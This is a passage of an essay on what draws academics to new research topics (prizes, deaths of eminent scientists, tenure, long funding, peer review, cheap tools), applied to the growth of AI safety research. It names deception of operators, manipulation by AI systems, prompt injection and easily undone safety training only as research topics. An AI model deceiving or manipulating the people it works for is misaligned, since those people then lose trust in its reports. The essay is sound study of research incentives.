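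Topics grow more after prizes for recent work than after prizes for older work, but this could be due to either the prize or the topic itself. Uzzi told Physics World that a prize for recent work makes people expect a boom, whereas a prize for older work may lead them to think the best opportunities have gone. But newer topics also tend to have more left to discover, with or without a prize.

*The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) compared prizewinners with matched scientists who had not won, and found that winners more often worked in areas that were new to them. If committees favour people who move into new areas early, some prizewinning topics were probably already about to grow when the prize was awarded.

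The speed of the growth is another reason for caution, because many projects take more than a year to plan, carry out and publish. Part of the early rise probably came from work already under way. Some of it could also be relabelling, since the database assigned papers to topics partly by their wording, and authors may mention a topic more readily once it has won a prize.

The comparison may also exaggerate the effect if prizes draw scientists away from the matched topics. Suppose six topics each attract 100 new scientists a year, and a prize draws four from each of the other five to the winning topic. The winning topic now gets 120 and the others get 96 each. The measured gap is 25%, although the winning topic's intake rose by only 20% and science as a whole gained nobody.

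A stronger design would compare the winners' topics with those of shortlisted runners-up, whom the judges also considered promising. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran made a similar comparison of individual careers, between winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and contenders who had equally strong early records. Prize committees have the shortlists needed to do the same for topics. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that prizes attract some researchers, but the 37% figure is probably too high as an estimate of how many.

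### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Nobody chooses which topics will lose a leading scientist to an early death, so these deaths offer a cleaner test of how eminent scientists affect others' choices. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. They came from an elite of 12,935, about 5% of academic life scientists, who had unusually large grants, high citation counts, many patents, early-career prizes or membership of a national academy.

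Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that an eminent scientist had led in the five years before dying and gathered other papers on the same subject, using the same text-matching algorithm as Myers's study of NIH grants. They used difference-in-differences to compare the resulting 3,076 narrow subfields with 31,142 led by eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched the leaders on age and the papers on journal, year, number of authors and citations.

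After a scientist died, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written about 11% of the papers in these subfields, not counting the dead scientist's own. In a subfield with 100 papers, co-authors' output would fall from 11 to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total rose by about 5%, which is too small and uncertain to distinguish confidently from no change. NIH grants fell by 23% among co-authors and rose by 12% among others.

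Most of the extra papers came from researchers who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and few came from rival specialists. The newcomers used ideas from elsewhere to address the subfield's central questions, and their contributions were often important. The number of outsiders' papers among the 1% most cited in biomedicine rose by 38%, while the number of their little-cited papers did not increase.

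This is good evidence that the deaths caused researchers to take up work in the affected subfields, because affected and unaffected subfields had followed similar paths beforehand and the main results held for both sudden and expected deaths. Most of the effect came from the deaths of relatively young scientists. The newcomers did not publish more in total, however, so their extra work in one subfield replaced work they would have done in others.

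### How the same person can attract and deter

The fall in co-authors' output shows how much a leading scientist can attract people to a topic. Co-authors get ideas, data and introductions from the scientist, and others are more likely to notice their papers. In the decision rule, this raises both their resources (M) and their expected recognition (R).

An outsider with a different approach may expect less recognition, because people in the field already look to its leader for answers. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that leaders kept others out. Only three of the 452 leaders had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before their death, and another three had edited a journal. But outsiders' papers rose by 13% after a scientist with above-median citations died, compared with an imprecisely estimated 4% for the rest. This suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to compete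 with someone so prominent.

The leader's circle may also keep discouraging newcomers after the leader's death. Outsiders' papers increased less in subfields where researchers shared a narrow set of methods or mostly worked with each other, and where more of the dead scientist's co-authors sat on funding panels. These are correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance. The study covers only biomedicine, where research tends to divide into small, fairly separate communities.

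Unlike an established biomedical subfield, a newly recognised safety problem has few leaders to compete with, and an eminent supporter can reassure others that the problem is respectable. The deterrent effect of eminent scientists should matter more later, if a few well-known groups come to define which questions and methods count. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that control by leading scientists could even help a field at first by establishing shared assumptions and methods, but they could not test this.

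A field that wants newcomers would therefore benefit from eminent people who endorse the problem without seeming to dominate the work on solving it. The number of AI safety papers with no known connection to the field's established organisations and funders has grown rapidly. This suggests that the field's leading groups have not kept outsiders away, though some of these papers' authors may have personal ties to those groups.

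### The shortage of major prizes in computer science

Computer scientists have fewer chances than most researchers to win a famous prize. In *The “Missing Nobels”*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026) screened about 2,700 international prizes, selected the 99 most prestigious, and ranked these on expert opinion, Wikipedia views, news coverage, prize money and age. Computer scientists won about 1.4 of these prizes a year for every thousand computer science academics at leading American universities, while the equivalent rate for physicists and astronomers was about five. The winners came from all over the world, so these rates are useful for comparing fields but don't measure an American academic's chance of winning.

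None of the 99 prizes is specifically for AI. Only three are for early- or mid-career scientists, who have the most reason to care about recognition because many still need a permanent job. Even for established researchers, prizes can come very late. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn began work on the internet's basic communication rules in 1973 and received the Turing Award for it about three decades later.

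*Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) lists 125 computer science prizes, which went to 5,416 scholars between 1965 and 2022. Most are less famous outside the field, but researchers choosing a topic may care more about the opinion of other computer scientists. The main machine-learning conferences have grown rapidly, so the shortage of famous prizes has not kept people out of AI.

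A funder could still create a prize for AI safety. Half of the 99 prizes date from after 1980, and the Abel Prize in mathematics, first awarded in 2003, already ranks seventh. Building a prize's reputation seems to be getting more expensive, since the number of top prizes has risen by about 40% since 2000 while their total prize money has doubled. But large sums are not always necessary. The Fields Medal, for mathematicians under 40, ranks fifth and pays only 15,000 Canadian dollars.

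Jin and colleagues' results suggest that a prize for recent research within one discipline would attract the most newcomers. Agarwal and colleagues favour prizes for early-career scientists and conditions that support further research, but only four of the 91 top prizes that pay money restrict how winners can spend it. A prize for recent AI safety work by young academics, with funding for a new student, would combine these ideas, but nobody has tested how many people it would bring in.

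### Warnings from eminent AI researchers

No study appears to have compared academics influenced by an endorsement, conference track, workshop or award for AI safety with similar academics who were not. The evidence instead consists of dates, counts and individual careers.

The most prominent endorsements came from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

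Hinton has contributed mainly through public warnings. Bengio also changed his research topic, and in 2025 he launched LawZero to develop safer kinds of AI. Few academics could do this with so little risk to their careers. *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* cites evidence that Nobel laureates change their research more than their peers after winning. That makes prizewinners promising people to approach about a new problem, although successful machine-learning researchers in general were slower to adapt to deep learning.

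Some senior academics, including Stuart Russell, had started working on safety before the warnings. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. The warnings cannot explain their decisions, but it may have been easier for others to follow once a few respected people had made the change.

The timing is consistent with Hinton and Bengio's warnings having had an effect. AI safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences jumped in 2024, and many of that year's papers would have begun after the warnings. But ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and researchers were gaining access to much more capable models in the same months as the warnings. Those changes could have produced the same rise without the warnings.

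LeCun offers a possible comparison with Hinton and Bengio because he shared their Turing Award but has publicly rejected the claim that AI threatens human survival. An analyst could match former students and co-authors of all three on specialism and career stage, then see whether those linked to Hinton and Bengio moved further towards safety after May 2023. The result would not be conclusive, because the three groups differ in other ways, including where they work. It could still show whether the warnings mainly influenced people with personal ties to the speakers.

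Mila, the institute that Bengio founded, was among the organisations that led the most safety papers in the LessWrong count. We would expect this if eminent people attract those around them, but Mila is also very large, and its count may be too high.

### Alignment tracks, workshops and paper awards

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest general AI conferences. It added a track for safe and robust AI in 2023 and one specifically for alignment in 2025. In its call for the 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) said it wanted academics to see alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

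The AAAI track has separate review criteria, under which reviewers ask whether a paper addresses a central problem in making AI systems safe and aligned, and whether it engages with earlier alignment research. Authors must choose between this track and the main one, because AAAI does not transfer papers between them. The separate track gives safety researchers a better chance of finding reviewers who understand the problem. It also requires newcomers to learn the field's literature before they submit, which makes it harder for them to switch fields but discourages them from superficially relabelling other work as safety research.

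Few figures are available for the alignment track itself. Its 2025 papers fill a 586-page volume (AAAI, 2025), which would be about 65 papers if each ran to nine pages, the maximum in the latest call. The 2026 conference received 30,948 submissions in total, up from 15,532 a year earlier (AAAI, 2026). Nearly 29,000 of those went to the main track, according to the proceedings (AAAI, 2026). The other tracks together therefore received roughly 2,000 submissions, and only some of those were for alignment.

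Total submissions doubled in a year, so even a doubling of alignment submissions would not show that the track had attracted anyone. Some authors may also have sent it papers that would otherwise have gone to the main track. A better test would compare authors whose first alignment paper the track narrowly accepted with those whose paper it narrowly rejected. If the accepted authors were much more likely to write another alignment paper, publication in the track probably helped keep them in the field. The comparison would not show how many people entered the field because of the track.

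The track has broadened quickly. For the February 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) lists 22 keywords, up from 12 the year before. The additions include AI control and monitoring, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads) and manipulation by AI systems. A fifth review criterion now gives credit for datasets, measurements and tools that other researchers can use. These changes open the track to more kinds of researcher, but they will make submission numbers harder to compare between years.

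Workshops are easier for newcomers than full conferences because most accept shorter or less finished papers, and authors can often submit the work to a full conference later. AAAI has hosted a workshop called SafeAI since 2019. At NeurIPS in 2022, the organisers of a workshop on machine-learning safety offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for explaining how a paper related to catastrophic risks from AI. The explanation prize could have encouraged researchers to think about a new problem, or only to add a few paragraphs to work they had already done.

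The field has also started to hold larger meetings. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, which brought together two communities that seldom co-author papers. Such meetings help newcomers find co-authors, but people who travel to a safety conference are usually interested already, so attendance is a poor measure of how many academics a meeting has recruited.

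Safety papers have also won awards at the main machine-learning conferences. ICML 2024 gave one of its best-paper awards to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which tested whether arguments between AI models help less knowledgeable judges reach correct answers. ICLR 2025 gave an award to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a study of why safety training is easy to undo. Both papers competed with work from across machine learning, which shows that researchers can work on safety and still win awards at the field's general conferences.

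AAAI did less to honour alignment in 2026. At its opening ceremony, it presented five general awards for outstanding papers and two for papers in its social-impact track, but none of the winning papers was about alignment. Adding an award for the alignment track would cost little. It would honour recent work within a single discipline, which are two of the conditions that, in the study of prizes, went with faster growth. But one paper award is a much smaller honour than most of the prizes in that study. An AAAI award also could not have started the growth in safety research, which was under way before the ICML award in July 2024.

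### Has association with activists put academics off?

Much of the early writing on catastrophic AI risk came from outside universities, including from LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit. Many senior academics thought it too speculative. In 2009 an AAAI panel of leading researchers reported general scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, but supported research on making complex systems behave predictably. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, said in 2015 that worrying about hostile AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

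The 2023 warnings also provoked objections. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential critique of language models, argued that the pause letter drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. They also criticised its links to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. An ethics researcher who agreed with them might have become less willing to publish work labelled as AI safety.

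These reactions show that AI safety's reputation could put academics off, but not how many it did. Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own groups, but this is weak evidence that the reputation kept them apart, since specialists in any two subjects mostly work with their own colleagues. Comparing academics' attitudes to the field would not settle the question either, because those who dislike it may never have wanted to work on its problems.

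A randomised experiment could measure part of the effect. Researchers could show academics the same project described either as a way to prevent AI catastrophe or as a way to make AI systems reliable, and ask whether they would supervise a student on it. If fewer agreed under the first description, the description would be deterring them. Their answers might still differ from what they would do with a real student and real funding.

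Stigma probably affected how academics described their work more than the work itself. A machine-learning researcher could study robustness or interpretability without mentioning extinction or joining the safety community. Researchers who wanted to study AI systems that deceive their operators had fewer neutral terms for their work, so stigma may have discouraged them more.

If so, endorsements from people like Hinton and Bengio could raise the count of safety papers by persuading academics to take up new problems, and by making others comfortable using the word "safety" for work they were already doing. The main conference count cannot separate these effects. Classifying papers by their methods and experiments instead of their titles and abstracts, including papers from before 2023, would better show how much the research itself had changed.

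## How do hiring, tenure and peer review steer the choice?

Nearly all researchers need jobs, promotions and publishable papers, while few win a major prize. The American tenure system is useful for studying these everyday rewards because professors gain strong job security at a known point in their careers. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who gained tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after.

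### What professors do after tenure

The professors' output rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. Output then stayed close to that peak in ten of the disciplines, including computer science, but fell in business, economics, mathematics, political science and sociology, where people mostly work alone or in small teams. Tripodi suggests in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* that teams and steady funding may keep output up in laboratory-based fields.

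After tenure, hit papers made up a smaller share of professors' work, and professors generally published fewer hits a year. Their papers also became more unusual, in that they cited combinations of journals that other papers rarely cite together.

To see whether professors also changed topic, Tripodi and colleagues studied 8,963 professors with at least five papers before tenure and at least five after. They linked any two papers by the same person that shared a reference, and used an algorithm to sort the linked papers into topics. About two-thirds of the professors published on at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Almost all kept at least one earlier topic. A newly tenured machine-learning professor is therefore more likely to add a safety project than to move into safety entirely.

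When professors started a new topic, their papers on it became hits more often than their later papers on old topics. This may not contradict the pivot penalty, because a topic can be new to a professor without being far from their earlier work. The algorithm also ignored papers that shared no references with the professor's other papers, so it probably missed many unsuccessful one-off attempts.

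### Separating tenure from age

To check whether aging explained the change in professors' research around tenure, Tripodi and colleagues grouped them by how many years after their doctorate they gained tenure, from 6 to 14. Output in every group stopped climbing around the time of tenure. If age explained the pattern, the groups should have peaked at about the same career age.

They also compared the professors' output with that of four other groups:

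- people with similar doctorates who had not gained tenure by the end of the period
- people with similar doctorates who had moved to Britain, France or Germany
- people with similar doctorates who worked for US government bodies such as national laboratories
- staff at two large universities whose posts did not lead to tenure.

None of these groups had the same sharp turn in output. This is good evidence that output follows the tenure timetable, but it does not prove that the professors were responding to incentives. Universities may promote people soon after an unusually productive period, which would also produce a peak just before tenure. The main sample also includes only people who succeeded.

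The evidence that tenure frees people to change topic is much weaker, because the four comparisons covered output, not topics. Many researchers would start something new in any five-year stretch of mid-career. If 60% of similar researchers without tenure did so, tenure could account for only about 7 percentage points of the two-thirds, but if 30% did, it could account for about 37.

The novelty of professors' papers rose gradually, with no obvious break at tenure. Tripodi and colleagues compared papers by the same professor in the same subfield and found that those published after tenure were 1.6 percentage points more likely to count as novel. The difference was 0.7 points among papers in the same journal. These changes are small. However, *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research* (Kellogg Insight, 2025), published by the business school where several of the researchers work, describes professors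 as "much more likely" to do work new to science after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues call the link between tenure and novelty correlational.

### Long funding that tolerates failure

Funders can provide some of the same security without changing anyone's employment contract. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists who held NIH grants with those supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American philanthropy that gives researchers long, flexible funding and tolerates early failure. According to an MIT News report on a draft of the study, NIH grants lasted three to five years, had more specific aims and stopped immediately if the agency did not renew them.

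The draft covered the work through 2006 of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI chooses people who are already successful, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with two other distinguished groups, 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects. They gave more weight to the scientists in these groups who most resembled HHMI's, and used difference-in-differences to compare how the groups changed.

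The HHMI scientists later produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and their articles' keywords suggested that they were exploring new subjects. This is stronger evidence about topic choice than the tenure study's, because it compares changes in direction between two groups. But HHMI's selectors may have spotted promise that didn't show in publication records, and an HHMI appointment brings prestige as well as tolerance of failure. The study therefore can't show how much of the difference came from that tolerance. Nintil, a blog that covers research funding, calls the effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true", and doubts that a programme for a narrow elite would work as well if expanded.

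Researchers often say that ordinary grants make them cautious. *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* reports 61 comments from researchers in 11 groups on how funding affects novelty and risk, and most were negative. Some said funders weigh an applicant's record so heavily that people dare not move far from their own discipline. That fits Myers's finding that NIH calls mostly attract scientists who already do similar work.

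If HHMI's results carry over to AI safety, longer grants should help most with problems that take years to define. A mathematician could spend the first year of a five-year grant learning what alignment researchers have already tried, which a one-year AI Forge project would not allow. No one has tested this by comparing long and short grants in AI safety, and some of the field's experiments take only a few months anyway.

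### How novel papers fare

Even with secure funding, researchers may avoid a new problem if journals reject the work or nobody cites it. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together. The less those journals had in common, the higher the article's novelty score. Only 11% of articles were novel, and those with the top 1% of scores in their field were classed as highly novel.

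| Outcome over 14 years | Highly novel articles compared with similar articles that were not novel |
|---|---|
| Spread of citation counts | 15% wider |
| Odds of being among the 1% most cited in the field and year | 40% higher |
| Odds of a citation from another top-1% article | 26% higher |
| Impact factor of the journal (roughly, its average citations per article) | 18% lower |

These differences are small in absolute terms. If an ordinary article had a 1% chance of reaching the top group, a highly novel one would have about a 1.4% chance.

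The delay in citations matters more for careers. Highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, and more likely from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. A highly novel paper from an assistant professor's third year would reach the tenure committee just as its advantage began to appear, and a moderately novel one would probably not help. Machine-learning papers tend to collect citations quickly, so the delay may be shorter for them.

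Novel articles also gained their extra citations mainly from other fields. A computer scientist whose safety paper interests economists might get little credit from a committee that consults only computer scientists.

The pivot penalty concerns work that is new to the researcher, which is different from work that is new to science. A researcher who takes up a problem that is new to everybody could face both slow recognition for the idea and a lasting pivot penalty.

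Wang and colleagues interpret the lower impact factors as a sign that novel papers are harder to publish in leading journals. But they had data only on published articles, so they could not tell whether leading journals had rejected the novel papers or researchers had sent them to lower-impact journals to begin with. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) also had access to rejected manuscripts. In *Is novel research worth doing*, they studied 20,538 submissions to two leading biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 to 47 physics journals.

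These journals accepted 32% of submissions on average. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, after allowing for differences such as the number of authors. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured conventionality separately, by how familiar the typical combination of cited journals was. The journals accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* preferred less conventional work. A manuscript can score highly on both measures if it cites one unusual combination of journals among otherwise familiar ones.

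This suggests that newcomers to AI safety could write mostly for specialists in their existing field and introduce one new safety question. Reviewers of a reinforcement learning paper, for example, would then not have to accept an unfamiliar question, method and literature all at once. However, the study covered biology and physics journals, and machine-learning conferences use different reviewers and much shorter deadlines.

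Novel papers may also take longer to get through review. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) reports a study of about 700,000 publications that linked greater novelty to a longer wait between submission and acceptance. That delay would add to the slow start in citations.

Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a theory by Gross and Bergstrom that could explain why journals seem more open to novelty than funders. Researchers with a finished paper can use their results to persuade sceptical reviewers, whereas grant applicants have only a plan. Conceptual work on AI safety may face the same disadvantage as a grant proposal, since it often has no such results.

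### Do citation incentives discourage exploration?

The economists Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen argue in *Exploration in science and ranking journals by novelty* that the way universities and funders use citations discourages scientists from exploring new ideas. They say scientists gain honours and promotions through citations and publication in prestigious journals, neither of which depends on whether the work explores anything new. Successful novel research earns more citations than successful conventional research, but not enough to make up for its higher risk of failure, so scientists who respond to these rewards will explore too little. Bhattacharya and Packalen add that the pressure may destroy the curiosity that brought people into science.

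The claim about risk is based on Foster and colleagues' study of biomedical chemistry, which had no data on how often novel projects fail. Bhattacharya and Packalen also cite the study as evidence that biomedical scientists have become less likely to pursue novel research, but the share of studied links that were already familiar hardly changed as the number of untried links grew. That could mean scientists were missing more opportunities, but not that they had become much more conservative.

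In *Neophilia Ranking of Scientific Journals* (2015), Bhattacharya and Packalen propose ranking journals by how often their articles use recently introduced words and phrases, which they treat as signs of new ideas. They tried this on 126 medical journals. A score of 1.5 means that a journal's articles were 50% more likely than the average medical article to build on a fairly new idea. Bhattacharya and Packalen present the ranking as a way to solve the coordination problem that keeps scientists out of new areas. They hope that funders and universities would reward publication in high-scoring journals, and that journals would then compete to publish such work.

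Bhattacharya and Packalen's own results somewhat weaken the case against citations, because more highly cited journals also tended to publish more innovative work, with exceptions among the most prestigious. A ranking based on new vocabulary could also favour fashionable topics. In 2023, almost any paper about large language models would have scored well, whether it dealt with a serious risk or with writing better advertisements. Researchers would also have more reason to relabel their work, although Bhattacharya and Packalen expect concern for reputation to stop most people from merely mentioning new ideas.

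The desire for citations may have slowed the first researchers to enter AI safety and then attracted later ones, as the theoretical models of topic choice suggest. It therefore does not necessarily discourage researchers from taking up AI safety today.

### Which safety problems suit conference review

Machine-learning reviewers have to judge papers within a few months, so they favour claims they can check. If one team reports that a training method halves the number of harmful answers from an existing model, a reviewer can look at the test, the comparison methods and the size of the improvement. Another team might ask what it would mean for a system more capable than its supervisors to accept correction. No such system exists to test, and researchers may not yet agree on what would count as an answer.

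Conferences publish theory, so a paper on an alignment question can be accepted without an experiment if somebody turns the question into a theorem. Researchers are most likely to struggle to publish earlier, while they are still trying to define the problem. The main conferences have accepted far fewer theoretical papers on agent foundations than papers on interpretability. Reviewers' preferences could explain part of that gap, but researchers may also have submitted very few papers on agent foundations or published them elsewhere.

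*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the pressure for concrete results. It argues that peer review forces researchers to offer specific solutions to specific problems, and that vague problems may be keeping excellent academics out of the field. One commenter replied that the need to publish leads academics towards current systems and problems they can solve quickly, and away from the central difficulties. Another doubted that anyone could usefully simplify the problems before the field understood them better.

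A clear definition makes a problem easier for academics to take up, but researchers can define it so narrowly that solving it does little for safety. Interpretability has attracted many academics partly because they can break it into experiments on existing models. Acceptance at a conference does not show whether those experiments will help people control much more capable systems.

Judging how reviewers treat safety submissions requires knowing how many they reject as well as how many they accept. If safety made up 8.3% of accepted papers and 12% of submissions, its acceptance rate would be about 30% below average. If it made up only 6% of submissions, the rate would be nearly 40% above average. ICLR makes rejected submissions and their reviews public, so analysts could calculate the rate for safety papers and check whether conceptual papers do worse than experimental ones with similar authors.

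### Jobs and students

Many students seem interested in AI safety. Applications to the MATS fellowship programme rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard interpretability researcher whom Boston University had hired as a professor, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was not short of students.

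Students can change what professors study. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' demand for supervisors, along with funders' demand for grant recipients, had pushed some academics in natural language processing (research on computers and human language) to embrace mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts.

Keeping these researchers in universities is harder. Transformer reports that the average stipend for a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But universities can offer more freedom, since a professor doesn't need a communications department's permission to publish an embarrassing result about a commercial model. A former OpenAI employee described a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff examined papers for unflattering implications,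 and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

Donors could add academic posts by funding professorships in AI safety. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter predicted that universities would take the money, carry on with their existing work and add the word "safety" to their press releases. A donor could reduce that risk by supporting a particular person with a record in the field, but this might only move an existing safety researcher between employers. A better measure of uptake would be how many of the professor's students and colleagues began working on safety.

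### The dispute over publishing outside peer review

Many AI safety researchers publish first, or only, as preprints or posts on LessWrong, some because they believe AI is advancing too quickly for anything slower. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to spend writing.

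Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that across machine learning, publishing at a conference adds less to an author's influence because most people in the field have already seen the important papers on social media by the time it takes place. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems, including overworked reviewers who hand the task to chatbots.

David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, has argued that safety research loses something by staying away from academic venues. In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers had given for not publishing there: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Only the last reason has much to do with speed. Krueger also warned that some claims on LessWrong made established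 academics think its users were confident about things they did not understand.

Saphra compared academics' earlier suspicion of the alignment community to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, can be difficult for academics to join because applicants must first earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

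Peer review need not delay the spread of a result, because researchers can post a preprint immediately and submit the same paper to a conference. The main drawback is the weeks they spend writing the paper, answering reviewers and sometimes resubmitting. That may be a poor use of time for a small non-profit whose readers already follow its work. But a doctoral student who wants an academic job almost has to publish this way, since few hiring committees would give a forum post the same weight as a NeurIPS paper.

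Publishing separately probably does make it harder for academics to enter, as the critics argue. A newcomer has to find the relevant posts, decide which to trust and explain them to reviewers who have never heard of them. But the many safety papers without known backing suggest that outsiders can still enter the field. The effect may be greatest for subjects such as AI control, which academics could easily miss if they looked only at the main conferences.

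### Do tenure incentives keep academics away from AI safety?

The number of AI safety papers at the main conferences grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, without any general reform of tenure. The tenure system alone therefore can't explain why there were so few in 2019, though a common explanation for academia's slow start is that professors could not risk working on AI safety before tenure.

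Tenure rules may have influenced whether researchers took up AI safety, because the same rules can discourage a topic at one time and encourage it later. Tenure committees in computer science value papers at ICML and NeurIPS. When those conferences published almost nothing on AI safety, an assistant professor had little reason to expect that work on it would count toward tenure. Now that they accept hundreds of safety papers a year, such work can support a tenure case just as other machine-learning research can.

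The growth also doesn't prove that assistant professors have taken up safety work. The conference counts do not separate them from students, company researchers and tenured professors, who could have written most of the papers. The professors in Tripodi and colleagues' study had all gained tenure by 2015, before the growth began, so that study can't show whether assistant professors contributed to it. Analysts could link more recent university staff lists to safety papers and check whether professors become more likely to write one just after tenure. They would need the same comparison for researchers outside the tenure system, because researchers in general became more likely to work on safety over these years.

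Tenure could influence which safety problems people choose more than whether they enter the field. An assistant professor has good reason to pick a problem that can produce several papers within six years, such as testing defences for language models, and to leave the question of how to define safe behaviour in much more capable systems until later. If assistant professors do choose this way, tenured professors should write a larger share of the conceptual papers than of the experimental ones. Seniority might produce the same pattern without tenure, so this test would need a comparison with countries where academic jobs work differently.

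## Do data, software, computing power and access to models open up a problem?

A new tool can bring researchers into a subject without any change in how universities hire or how conferences review papers. Two studies come close to showing that this effect is causal. In each, a research tool that had been expensive or legally restricted suddenly became easy to use, and new people started using it.

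### A cheap motion sensor

In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 accessory for its Xbox games console that tracked players' movements in three dimensions. Researchers who wanted such data had been using cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and writing their own software to clean up and interpret the images. A week after the launch, a Spanish student released a program that let other devices read the sensor, and Microsoft soon dropped its threats of legal action.

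In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) used this surprise to test how a tool affects topic choice. They took papers from the four years before the launch and the four years after from a large database of computer science and electrical engineering. They matched people who worked on motion sensing with others who had similar output, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics before the launch, then compared how the two groups changed, using difference-in-differences.

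| Change relative to matched researchers | Had published on motion sensing before Kinect | First published on it after Kinect |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the group, before matching | 12,549 | 9,590 |
| Papers a year | +9% | +65% |
| Different topics covered a year | +5% | +43% |

The newcomers also published 36% more on subjects other than motion sensing. One had studied sound waves and went on to detect seizures in infants by combining audio with video.

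The 65% figure is less reliable than the 9% figure because Furman and Teodoridis identified newcomers by what they did after the launch, so everyone in that group wrote at least one more paper. A laboratory that hired three students in 2011 would probably have published more even without Kinect, and would also have been more likely to try a new device. For the 9% figure, they selected people only by what they had published before Kinect existed.

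Better evidence of entry comes from people publishing in the database for the first time. From 2008 to 2010, about one of them started with a motion-sensing paper for every 100 who started on something else. By 2014 the ratio was 2.5 to 100. If the ratio had stayed at its 2010 level, about 1,200 people would have entered through motion sensing in 2014, instead of 2,985. These counts have no comparison group, so growing interest in robotics could explain part of the rise. The launch also attracted a lot of publicity, and Furman and Teodoridis cannot separate the effect of the publicity from that of the tool.

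They think Kinect helped more by reducing the expertise needed than by saving money. Rich universities could already afford the older cameras, yet both rich and poorer institutions were among those with the largest increases in highly cited motion-sensing papers. In the decision rule, Kinect lowered the switching cost (C), because a roboticist no longer had to learn specialist programming skills to use three-dimensional data.

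### Lifting restrictions on engineered mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue, and Onco mice carried genes that made them prone to cancer. DuPont's licence required academics to report their progress every year, restricted them from sharing mice with colleagues and gave the company a claim on revenue from any commercial use. Few universities signed it. Scientists could try to develop their own mouse, but that took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

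The NIH negotiated agreements with DuPont in 1998 for Cre-lox mice and in 1999 for Onco mice. Academics could then get the mice under a simple free licence through the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect through citations, since scientists who use an engineered mouse usually cite the paper that first described it. It compared 130 papers on the affected mice with 2,041 papers on mice whose availability had not changed.

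Once the agreements had had time to influence publications, the affected papers gained 30% more citations per year relative to the comparison papers. The increase was 22% in the first three years of that period and 43% later. Murray and colleagues then divided the citations by whether they came from people, places and subjects previously connected with a given mouse.

| Measure | New to that mouse | Previously connected with it |
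|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5% |

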